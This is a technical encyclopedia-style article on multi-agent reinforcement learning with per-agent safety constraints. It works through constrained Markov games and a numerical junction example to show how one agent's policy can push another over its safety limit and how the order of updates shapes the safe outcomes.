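# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with per-agent safety constraints

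## Agents, policies, costs and limits

Multi-agent reinforcement learning with per-agent safety constraints is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in the same environment, each with its own limits on the harm or risk it may incur. The agents may be warehouse robots, cars at a junction, or the separately controlled limbs of one simulated robot. Each agent's actions affect the others' risks, so an agent can stay within its own limits and still cause another to exceed its limits. During learning, a change in one agent's behaviour may also change which behaviours are safe for the others.

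### One agent with limits

In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and finds itself in a new state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the expected sum of its rewards:

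$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the agent free to try anything that might raise the return. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. An engineer who subtracts a penalty for accidents from the reward has to guess the size of the penalty beforehand, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a weighted sum does not guarantee that the agent meets any particular safety requirement.

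The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and safety apart. It adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$, which count unsafe events much as the reward counts useful ones, and a limit $d_j$ for each. Write $J_{C_j}(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of cost $C_j$ under the policy $\pi$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_j}(\pi)\le d_j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

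The difference between the limit and the current expected cost is the slack.

An MDP with finitely many states and actions and no cost limits always has a best policy without any randomness. Once there are limits, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, the best policy may have to mix actions to meet them exactly. For example, suppose a delivery driver chooses each morning between a ring road, which allows 10 deliveries a day with no near misses, and a short cut past a school, which allows 14 deliveries with an average of 0.4 near misses. Each day is one decision, so discounting doesn't matter. If the limit is 0.24 near misses a day, always taking the short cut breaks it, while always taking the ring road gives up deliveries that the limit would allow. The best policy takes the short cut with probability 0.6, which gives an expected cost of 0.24 near misses and an expected 12.4 deliveries a day.

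### Changing a policy a little at a time

Nobody can compute the best policy for a large problem directly, so a learning algorithm starts with some policy, uses it to collect data, changes it somewhat and repeats. Suppose the driver currently takes the short cut on half the days, averaging 12 deliveries and 0.2 near misses a day.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy achieves on average from the same state. It is written $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The short cut has an advantage of $14-12=+2$ deliveries, and the ring road has an advantage of $-2$. Cost advantages are defined in the same way, but a positive value means that the action has a higher expected cost than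 the policy's average. The short cut has a cost advantage of $+0.2$ near misses.

A new policy's return minus the old policy's return equals the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states it visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. The algorithm has no data on those states yet, so it uses the states that the old policy visited. The resulting estimate is a surrogate for the true return or cost.

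The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities lie from the old ones. For one state it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree. If the driver raises the probability of the short cut from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02. If the driver raises it to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two policies generally gives a different number, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. When there are many states, one takes either the average over the states visited or the largest value in any state.

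A trust region is the set of new policies whose KL divergence from the old one is at most some small number $\delta$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a ball in the space of policies with radius $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.03$ the driver may go from 0.5 to about 0.62 in one update, and no further. The point of the restriction is that the surrogate is trustworthy only near the old policy, since a policy that behaves very differently will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that after one update of this kind, with the surrogate cost held below its limit, the true cost exceeds the limit by at most

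$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound shrinks as $\delta$ shrinks. It is also very loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1: at $\gamma=0.99$ the denominator alone multiplies it by 10,000.

A multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is a price on cost. The agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the algorithm adjusts the price as it goes:

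$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over its limit and falls while there is slack. At a price of 5 the short cut is worth $14-5\times0.4=12$, more than the ring road's 10, and the driver always takes it. At a price of 15 it is worth 8 and the driver never does. The two are equal at a price of 10. There the driver has no reason to prefer one road to the other, so the price by itself does not single out the probability 0.6. A driver who responds to each new price with the best single road will swing back and forth, and will keep the limit only on average over many days.

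### Several agents

The constrained Markov game extends all this to $n$ agents. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set it out as follows. In state $s$ each agent $i$ draws an action $a^i$ from its own policy $\pi^i(a^i|s)$. The actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$, and the probability of the next state, $p(s'|s,\mathbf{a})$, depends on all of them. The joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

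$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a}|s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^i(a^i|s).$$

The product form means that the agents draw their actions independently given the state. For example, suppose exactly one of two cars at a junction should go, and each should go equally often. A single controller of both cars can arrange this with one coin toss, but if two drivers each decide independently to go with probability one half, both go a quarter of the time. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give this restriction as the reason one cannot simply treat the team as one agent and solve a CMDP, since the solution may not split into separate policies. The number of joint actions is another obstacle, because ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million.

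Real agents often see only part of the state. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), for instance, each agent's policy depends on its own observation, and the joint policy is still the product of the agents' policies.

Gu and colleagues give all agents one shared reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$. Alatur and colleagues also allow each agent its own reward. There may then be no joint policy that is best for every agent, so the usual aim is a constrained Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy that meets all limits and from which no agent can gain by a permitted change to its own policy alone.

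On the safety side, agent $i$ has cost functions $C^i_1,\dots,C^i_{m^i}$ and a limit $c^i_j$ for each. The upper index names the agent and the lower one the kind of cost. A joint policy is safe if

$$J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi})=\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i_j\Big]\le c^i_j\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every cost } j.$$

The cost and the limit belong to agent $i$, but $J^i_j$ is a function of the whole joint policy.

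A per-agent constraint limits each agent's own cost. Much of the literature instead uses a shared constraint, which puts one limit on a cost that belongs to the team. *SafeDiSTL*, for example, has a single cost and a single budget per episode. A team can meet a shared limit even when one agent exceeds its own. Suppose two delivery vans are each allowed 0.24 near misses a day, and one averages 0.10 and the other 0.30. Their total of 0.40 is within a team limit of 0.48, but the second van is over its own limit.

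Papers also differ over what an agent's immediate cost depends on. Gu and colleagues write $C^i_j(s,a^i)$, a function of the state and the agent's own action, so other agents affect its total cost only through the states that follow. In their example, a car that crosses on a red light may put no other car in danger at that instant, but the traffic it causes may create hazards soon afterwards. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, write each player's costs as functions of the state and the joint action, $C^i_j(s,\mathbf{a})$, so another player's action can raise a cost immediately. Collisions fit this form most naturally, because whether one car's decision to go causes a crash depends on what the other car does at the same time. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, each player has a private state that only it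 can influence, and the players affect one another only through their costs.

Joint-action costs are more general than own-action costs, since a joint-action cost can ignore the other agents' actions. A guarantee proved for joint-action costs therefore covers own-action costs, but not vice versa. A modeller can sometimes rewrite a joint-action cost as an own-action cost by recording the harmful event, such as a crash, in the next state and applying the cost one step later.

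### Limits on average and limits at every step

The limits so far apply to expected cumulative cost, the form that Kushwaha and colleagues treat as standard. They constrain only the average, so the driver's limit of 0.24 near misses a day permits a day with three, provided such days are rare enough.

Some hazards require a stricter limit that holds at every timestep. A robot joint can break the first time its torque exceeds the maximum, two cars must always keep a minimum distance, and a single excessive dose can injure a patient. An every-step limit requires $C(s_t,a_t)\le d$ at each time $t$, regardless of random events. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) applies such limits to several agents. Each agent has its own constraint functions, computed from its local observations, and must satisfy all of them at every timestep. Designers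 often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learning algorithm, such as a filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions.

The two forms overlap somewhat. If the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state it cannot leave, and 0 otherwise, the expected cumulative cost is essentially the discounted probability of failure, so a limit on the cost caps that probability. If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the average can meet the limit only if violations have probability zero, so a limit on the average becomes a limit at every step. An algorithm that keeps costs only approximately within their limits does not guarantee this.

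Problems also differ in when a limit has to hold. An agent that learns in a simulator can break its limits thousands of times without real harm, as long as its final policy keeps them, but a robot that learns on a factory floor needs every intermediate policy to be safe as well. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that most theoretical results cover the final policy, and that safety throughout learning is much harder to ensure and typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy.

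### Where the subject comes from

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak trace constrained decision processes to work by Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein in the 1960s, and credit Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz with the first study of constrained Markov games with finitely many states and actions. Altman and Shwartz's 2000 paper gave conditions under which a constrained Nash equilibrium exists in policies that do not change over time. Many of the early examples came from communication networks. For example, an audio application must lose as little data as possible while keeping its delay below a bound, on a network it shares with other applications trying to do the same. The work was mostly theory about whether equilibria exist, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak were still extending it in 2021 to games with infinitely many states.

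Learning methods came later. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used multipliers to train a team under constraints shared by all its members. (In an actor-critic method, one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.) Gu and colleagues brought per-agent limits to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policies. They wrote in 2021 that nobody had studied safe multi-agent learning rigorously and that it had no shared benchmark. They built two sets of test tasks and an algorithm, MACPO, that limits how much each agent's policy can change in one update. To their knowledge, MACPO and a simpler variant with multipliers were the first safety-aware methods to work on continuous control tasks, such as simulated walking robots, without a model of the environment.

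## Why a joint policy can be safe for one agent and unsafe for another

A joint policy requires a separate safety check for each agent. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, a joint policy is "i-feasible" if it meets all of player $i$'s limits, so it can be feasible for player 1 and not for player 2. This happens because players affect one another's costs and often differ in how much an event harms them and how much harm their limits allow.

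### How one agent affects another's costs

One agent can immediately raise another's cost if that cost depends on the joint action, as it does when agents collide. Alatur and colleagues call constraints on such costs "coupled".

An agent can also change the state that another agent meets later, as in the example from Gu and colleagues of the car that runs a red light. To put numbers on it, suppose car A reaches the lights one step before car B and runs them with probability $r$. If it does, the junction jams. Car B always drives on, at a cost of 1 if the junction is jammed and 0.1 if it is clear. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's expected cost is

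$$J_B=0.9\,\big(r\cdot 1+(1-r)\cdot 0.1\big)=0.09+0.81\,r.$$

If A never runs the lights, B's expected cost is 0.09. If A runs them half the time, B's expected cost is about 0.50. With a limit of 0.3, B violates its constraint when $r$, the fraction of the time A runs the lights, exceeds about 0.26, even though B's policy and cost function haven't changed. A may have no cost for running the lights, in which case it stays within its own limits however often it runs them.

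In this example, B's immediate cost depends only on the state and B's own action, so a record of B's costs doesn't show whether A contributed to them. Kushwaha and colleagues note that safe multi-agent learning may need a way to determine which agent is responsible for a violation, and the delay makes that harder.

Even without delayed effects of this kind, one agent's strategy can affect another's safety. In games with private states, such as those in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012), each player's costs, and therefore its constraints, still depend on everyone's strategies. One application is power control in wireless networks, where a phone that transmits at higher power sends its own data more reliably but interferes with its neighbours' signals, even if it doesn't affect their batteries or positions.

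### The junction game

In the following game, each agent acts only once, so the agents affect each other only through their simultaneous actions. A lorry (agent 1) and a cyclist (agent 2) arrive at a junction at the same time. The lorry goes without waiting with probability $p$, and the cyclist independently does the same with probability $q$. If both go, they collide or nearly do, and each incurs a cost of 1. If only the lorry goes, it passes too close to the waiting cyclist, who incurs a cost of 0.5. The table gives the lorry's cost first and the cyclist's second.

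| | Cyclist goes | Cyclist waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lorry goes** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Lorry waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The lorry incurs a cost only if both go, which has probability $pq$. The cyclist incurs 1 with probability $pq$ and 0.5 with probability $p(1-q)$. The expected costs and their limits are therefore

$$J_1=pq\le 0.5,\qquad J_2=pq+0.5\,p(1-q)=0.5\,p(1+q)\le 0.4.$$

Here are five joint policies:

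| $p$ | $q$ | Lorry's cost (limit 0.5) | Cyclist's cost (limit 0.4) | Total | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | nobody |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | cyclist |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 | cyclist |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | cyclist |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 1.665 | both |

At $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, the lorry is 0.1 below its cost limit, while the cyclist is 0.2 above its own. The two differ in both exposure and limits. The cyclist's extra exposure is the close pass, which adds $0.5\times0.8\times0.5=0.2$ to its cost. Without the close pass, the cyclist's cost would be 0.40, exactly at its limit. With it, the cost is 0.60, which would be too high even under the lorry's limit of 0.5. So at these values of $p$ and $q$, unequal exposure is enough to put the cyclist over its limit.

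Unequal limits alone can also make a joint policy safe for one agent and unsafe for the other. Suppose the close pass had zero cost, so that the lorry and the cyclist each had an expected cost of $pq$. At $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$ this would be 0.45, which is within the lorry's limit but over the cyclist's.

With the given costs and limits, the lorry never exceeds its limit while the cyclist is within its own, because the cyclist has a lower limit and a cost at least as high as the lorry's. This depends on the chosen limits. If the lorry's limit were 0.15, then at $p=0.4$ and $q=0.5$ the lorry's cost of 0.20 would exceed its limit, while the cyclist's cost of 0.30 would be within its own.

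The costs in the game are invented, but real road users also face unequal risks. The British government's factsheet on cyclists for 2023, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*, covers reported collisions from 2019 to 2023. Of the 953 cyclists who were casualties in collisions involving only them and one heavy goods vehicle, 56 (5.9%) died, compared with 242 of 61,881 (0.4%) in collisions with one car. These figures cover only cyclists, so they don't give the risk to the lorry's driver, but they show that the harm to a cyclist depends heavily on who else is involved. The game gives both parties the same cost for a collision, so it probably understates the difference between them.

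### The jointly safe set

The jointly safe set consists of all pairs $(p,q)$ that satisfy both inequalities. In this game the cyclist's inequality does all the work. It amounts to

$$p\le\frac{0.8}{1+q},$$

and any pair that satisfies it has $pq\le 0.8q/(1+q)\le 0.4$, which is already below the lorry's limit of 0.5. The most that the lorry may go without waiting is therefore 0.8 if the cyclist always waits, about 0.53 if the cyclist goes half the time, and 0.4 if the cyclist always goes. The lorry's own limit is far more permissive. When the cyclist goes half the time, the lorry could always go and still be exactly at its limit.

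Each joint policy is a point in a square with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other. The jointly safe set takes up about 55% of the square. In another 29% only the cyclist is over, and in the remaining 15% both are. (These percentages describe the shape of the set. They are not the chances that a learning algorithm ends up in each part.)

If $p$ is above 0.8, the cyclist exceeds its limit of 0.4 whatever it does, because even always waiting incurs a cost of $0.5p$. At $p=0.8$, the cyclist is safe only if it always waits. The lorry also has more influence on the cyclist's cost than the cyclist does. Around $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, reducing $p$ by 0.1 lowers the cyclist's cost by 0.075, while reducing $q$ by the same amount lowers it by only 0.04. A per-agent constraint limits one agent's cost, but a different agent may be better able to keep that cost low.

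The set of safe pairs is not a rectangle. The pairs $(0.8,\,0)$ and $(0.4,\,1)$ are both safe, but combining the lorry's policy from the first with the cyclist's policy from the second gives $(0.8,\,1)$, where the cyclist's cost is 0.8, twice its limit. The set therefore can't be described by one list of safe policies for the lorry and a separate list for the cyclist.

The set is also not convex, meaning that a point halfway between two safe points may be unsafe. The point halfway between $(0.8,\,0)$ and $(0.4,\,1)$ is $(0.6,\,0.5)$, where the cyclist's cost is 0.45. This happens because the agents must draw their actions independently. With a shared coin toss, the lorry and the cyclist could use $(0.8,\,0)$ on heads and $(0.4,\,1)$ on tails, and the cyclist's cost would be 0.4 either way. Without the shared toss, they sometimes end up with the dangerous combination $(0.8,\,1)$.

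### When the team is within its limit and an agent is not

The two limits in the junction game add up to 0.9. Suppose a designer replaces them with one shared constraint, that the total expected cost be at most 0.9:

$$J_1+J_2=0.5\,p(1+3q)\le 0.9.$$

At $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$ the total is 1.00, so the shared constraint also rules out this policy. At $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$ the total is 0.64, well within the shared limit of 0.9, but the cyclist incurs 0.48, which exceeds its own limit by 0.08. The shared constraint still holds because the lorry is 0.34 under its limit. In the most lopsided case, the lorry always goes and the cyclist always waits, so the total is only 0.5 but the cyclist bears all of it.

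Every joint policy that meets both individual limits also meets the shared one. About 75% of the square meets the shared limit, but only 55% meets both individual limits. In the policies that meet only the shared limit, the cyclist is always the one over its individual limit. A designer could protect the cyclist by lowering the shared limit, but it would have to come down to 0.4, because the cyclist bears the whole total when it always waits. That would forbid many policies that are safe for both. For example, if the cyclist always goes, the lorry could go at most 20% of the time instead of 40%.

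Kushwaha and colleagues mention a different team cost that records any violation by any agent. In the junction game, suppose this cost is 1 whenever either party incurs a cost. Its expected value is then $p$, because the cyclist incurs a cost whenever the lorry goes. This team cost is useless for judging the cyclist's behaviour because it stays the same as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, while the cyclist's expected cost doubles from $0.5p$ to $p$.

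Some researchers nevertheless think that a shared constraint is the right one for a cooperating team. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue that safety in such teams is inherently a property of the team, since a collision between two members can make the whole team fail. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) records the same objection to giving each agent its own constraints. There are also harms that belong to no agent in particular. In the example in *SafeDiSTL*, several robots carry one rigid payload, and if the payload hits an obstacle it is hard to say which robot's cost that should be. (A later section covers methods that divide such a cost among the agents.)

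Aydeniz and colleagues also compared team constraints with individual constraints in experiments. In one set of tasks, six to ten simulated rovers had to observe points of interest together, three or four rovers to a point, without colliding. In the version with individual constraints, each rover's limit was the team's limit divided by the number of rovers. As the number of rovers grew, the version with a team constraint earned higher rewards. In two other tasks, where the agents faced an opponent that was also learning, the two versions did not differ significantly.

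This comparison by Aydeniz and colleagues is weaker evidence for team constraints than it may appear. If the team's cost is no more than the sum of its members' costs, a team that keeps every member within an equal share of the limit also meets the team limit, but a team can meet the team limit while some members exceed their shares. The team version therefore had more policies to choose from, and one would expect its best reward to be at least as high. With individual constraints, each agent also estimated its cost from local information, while the estimate for the team constraint used information from all the agents. Aydeniz and colleagues say that joint information typically improves such estimates, though it scales less well to large teams. They also report average costs, which don't show whether a few rovers had most of the collisions.

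Equal shares also cause a problem when the agents differ. Half of 0.9 is 0.45, so at $p=0.8$ and $q=0.1$ the cyclist, at 0.44, would be within its share but over its limit of 0.4.

In some tasks, the choice between team and per-agent constraints makes no difference. Aydeniz and colleagues tested only team constraints in Safe MaMuJoCo, a set of simulated walking robots in which each agent controls some of the joints of one body. When a robot topples or gets too close to a wall, all its agents fail together, and they regard the two kinds of constraint as equivalent there. So if the agents also have equal limits, one cannot be safe while another is unsafe. A good result on these tasks shows that an algorithm can keep a team's costs low, but it is weak evidence of how the algorithm would handle cases like the lorry and the cyclist.

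The choice between limiting total harm and limiting harm to each agent depends on whether it matters who is harmed. If several robots belong to one warehouse and any collision stops the work, the owner may care only about the total. If the harm falls on people, or on machines with different owners, a low total doesn't protect whoever bears most of it. A shared reward doesn't settle the question, since agents can work towards the same goal and still run very different risks.

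### When nobody can endanger anybody else

There is a class of problems in which none of this arises. Suppose the state of the environment splits into a private state $s^i$ for each agent, and the following conditions hold:

- The starting states are independent, and each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action.
- Each agent's cost $C^i_j(s^i,a^i)$ depends only on its own state and action.
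- Each agent chooses its action by looking only at its own state.

The probability of everything that happens to the team is then a product with one factor for each agent:

$$P(\tau)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\rho^i(s^i_0)\prod_{t}\pi^i(a^i_t|s^i_t)\,p^i(s^i_{t+1}|s^i_t,a^i_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is the complete record of states and actions and $\rho^i$ is the distribution of agent $i$'s starting state. To find agent $i$'s expected cost, one adds up over everything that might happen to the others. Their factors sum to 1 and drop out, so $J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ depends on $\pi^i$ alone. The jointly safe set is then a product of individual ones:

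$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big\{\pi^i : J^i_j(\pi^i)\le c^i_j\ \text{for every } j\big\}.$$

If the lorry and the cyclist use separate roads, any safe policy for one is compatible with any safe policy for the other. Suppose the lorry incurs an expected cost of 0.6 whenever it goes without waiting, and the cyclist 0.5. With the same limits as before, the lorry is safe if $0.6p\le0.5$, or $p\le0.83$, and the cyclist is safe if $0.5q\le0.4$, or $q\le0.8$. The jointly safe set is now a rectangle, so each can choose a safe policy without knowing what the other does.

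One agent's policy can affect another's safety if the other agent observes and responds to its actions. Suppose two delivery vans work in different towns, and van B's driver hears by radio which kind of road van A has taken and chooses the same kind. Van A cannot cause an accident in B's town, but if A takes short cuts more often, B does too, and B's expected number of near misses rises. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games* rules this out by letting each player know only its own states and actions. If each player's costs also depended only on these, it could find its safe policies alone, as in an ordinary CMDP.

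Even when no agent can cause another to exceed its safety limit, the agents may still depend on one another for their reward. For example, if two such vans earn a bonus only when both finish by noon, the best policy for one depends on how fast the other drives.

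## How one agent's update changes what is safe for the next

The set of jointly safe policies depends only on the environment, the costs and the limits, so it stays the same throughout learning. A single agent controls only its own policy, so it cannot reach every point in that set by itself. Which of its policies are safe depends on the other agents' current policies, and so can change each time one of them updates.

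### The safe policies open to one agent

Alatur and colleagues write $\Pi_C$ for the jointly safe set and define, for each agent $i$,

$$\Pi_C^i(\pi_{-i})=\{\pi_i\in\Pi^i : (\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\in\Pi_C\},$$

where $\Pi^i$ contains all of agent $i$'s policies and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. This is agent $i$'s conditional safe set. It contains the policies that keep every limit, the other agents' as well as its own, for as long as the others don't change what they do.

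In the junction game's square of joint policies, with the lorry's $p$ along the bottom, the cyclist's conditional safe set is a slice of the jointly safe set, namely the safe part of the vertical line at the lorry's current $p$. When the lorry changes $p$, the line moves sideways and cuts the jointly safe set somewhere else. (If nobody can endanger anybody else, every slice is the same.)

The cyclist's limit requires $0.5\,p(1+q)\le 0.4$, which for a given $p$ means

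$$q\le\frac{0.8}{p}-1.$$

| Lorry's $p$ | Safe values of $q$ for the cyclist |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0 to 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0 only |
| 0.9 | none |

The cyclist's slice shrinks as the lorry goes more often, and it is empty above $p=0.8$. It grows when the lorry goes less often, so if $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the cyclist can safely go all the time instead of a third of the time. The cyclist has less effect on the lorry's slice, which is never empty because a lorry that always waits harms nobody.

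An agent might also ignore the other agents' limits and choose from its own-limit set, which contains every policy that keeps its own limits. Braouezec and Kiani (2021), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, write $X_i(x_{-i})$ for this set and $K_i(x_{-i})$ for the set of policies that keep every agent's limits. $K_i$ always lies inside $X_i$ because its policies must also keep the other agents' limits.

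For the cyclist the two sets are the same, because the lorry is never over its limit while the cyclist is within its own. For the lorry they can be very different. Suppose the current policies are $p=0.4$ and $q=0.2$, so that the lorry's cost is 0.08 and the cyclist's is 0.24. The lorry's own limit, $0.2p\le0.5$, allows any $p$, while the cyclist's limit allows $p$ only up to $0.8/1.2\approx0.67$. If the lorry goes as often as its own limit allows, it moves to $p=1$ and its cost is only 0.2. The cyclist's cost rises to 0.6, and it has no safe policy left, because even always waiting incurs a cost of 0.5, which is over its limit.

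Every agent has a safe policy available at its turn if the agents start from a safe joint policy, update in turn and each respect every limit. At a safe joint policy, each agent's conditional safe set contains at least its current policy. A safe update by one agent produces another safe joint policy, so the next agent can always keep its current policy. The algorithms in the next section rely on this fact. The argument fails if the starting joint policy is unsafe. At $p=q=0.9$, for example, the cyclist has no safe policy, and only the lorry can restore safety, by reducing $p$ to about 0.42 or less.

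### Updating together or in turn

Now suppose that both agents respect all the limits and share the reward $p+q$, the expected number of agents that go without waiting. They start at $(0.4,\,0.2)$ with a reward of 0.6. When an agent updates, it picks the best policy in its conditional safe set.

| Who updates | Result $(p,q)$ | Lorry's cost (limit 0.5) | Cyclist's cost (limit 0.4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
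| Both at once | (0.67, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Lorry, then cyclist | (0.67, 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Cyclist, then lorry | (0.4, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

When both update at once, the lorry moves to 0.67, which is safe as long as the cyclist stays at 0.2, and the cyclist moves to 1, which is safe as long as the lorry stays at 0.4. Each agent relied on the other's old policy, and the two updates together break both limits.

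When they take turns, they break no limits, but the result depends on who goes first. If the lorry goes first, it uses up all the cyclist's slack. The cyclist's largest safe $q$ is then $0.8/0.667-1=0.2$, which is its current value, so it can't improve. If the cyclist goes first, it moves all the way to 1 and the lorry can't improve. The team does much better when the cyclist goes first.

The order in which agents update does not always affect the total. Braouezec and Kiani mention a treaty that caps the combined emissions of several countries, so that each country may emit at most the cap minus what the others emit. Suppose five countries emit 10 units each under a cap of 60. If the first to update takes all 10 spare units, the other four cannot increase their emissions, but the total is 60 whichever country goes first. At the junction, the order also changes the total, because a reduction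 by the lorry does not allow an equal increase by the cyclist. Near $p=0.67$, each 0.01 that the lorry gives up allows the cyclist about 0.018 more, and near $p=0.4$ it allows about 0.05 more.

The lorry and the cyclist also cannot easily correct a bad order afterwards. To get from $(0.67,\,0.2)$ to $(0.4,\,1)$, the lorry would first have to reduce $p$ by 0.27. The reward would drop from 0.87 to 0.6 and recover only once the cyclist responded. A lorry that accepts only changes that immediately raise the reward will never make this reduction.

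Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, point out that each agent's update changes the directions in which the others can safely move. In their algorithm for finding safe states, the agents update one after another, in a new random order each round, so the same agent doesn't always go first. At the junction, this shuffling would produce each of the two sequential outcomes half the time, for an average reward of about 1.13, but it would not help a pair that had already reached the worse outcome.

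Smaller steps make the order matter less. Suppose each agent may raise its probability by at most 0.1 per turn. If the lorry updates first, the two finish at about $(0.6,\,0.33)$ with a reward of 0.93. If the cyclist updates first, they finish at about $(0.57,\,0.4)$ with a reward of 0.97. The gap between the two orders has almost disappeared, but both rewards are far below 1.40 because the agents divide the slack more evenly, which works poorly in this game.

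Small steps can also make simultaneous updates safe. If both agents raise their probabilities by 0.1 from $(0.4,\,0.2)$, the cyclist's cost is only 0.325. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, use this idea to let all players update at once without ever leaving the safe region. Each player adds to its reward a term that falls towards minus infinity as any slack approaches zero. Steps get shorter as the smallest slack shrinks, and no step uses up more than half of it.

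The guarantee covers potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes its strategy. The simplest case is a team with a shared reward, where that reward is the potential. The players must also start strictly inside the safe region and know exact gradients, which real learners have to estimate from data. Because the method is cautious, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for a similar method in games without such constraints.

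Agents that move one at a time and stay safe sometimes cannot reach the best outcome. In one of Jordan and Kamgarpour's examples, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ must lie between two small positive values. Both numbers must therefore be above one half or both below it. Neither player can cross one half alone without breaking a constraint, so players who take turns and stay safe never leave the part of the safe region where they started.

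### Two kinds of constrained equilibrium

Both sequential outcomes at the junction are constrained Nash equilibria, since neither agent can raise the reward by making a permitted change to its own policy. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the more general term "generalized Nash equilibrium", which covers any game in which one player's options depend on the others' choices. But there are two views of which changes are permitted, and they can lead to very different answers.

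*Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* lets a player switch to any policy that meets its own constraints, while Alatur and colleagues let an agent switch only to policies in its conditional safe set. In both versions, the equilibrium itself must meet every player's constraints. In *Constrained Games*, Altman and Solan (2009) argue that defining an equilibrium therefore requires specifying how much each player cares whether the others meet their constraints, as well as each player's own rewards and constraints. They study three attitudes toward this and find completely different equilibrium behaviour.

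The junction game shows how large the difference can be. If both agents respect all limits, every joint policy with

$$p(1+q)=0.8,\qquad 0.4\le p\le 0.8,$$

is an equilibrium, because the cyclist is exactly at its limit and any increase in $p$ or $q$ would take it over. There are infinitely many of these, with rewards from 0.8 at $(0.8,\,0)$ to 1.4 at $(0.4,\,1)$.

If each agent respects only its own limit, there are none. When $q$ is at most 0.5, the lorry's best permitted choice is $p=1$, and the cyclist's cost is then at least 0.5. When $q$ is above 0.5, the lorry chooses $p=0.5/q$, the largest value that keeps $pq$ within its limit, and the cyclist's cost is

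$$0.5\cdot\frac{0.5}{q}(1+q)=0.25\Big(1+\frac1q\Big)\ge 0.5.$$

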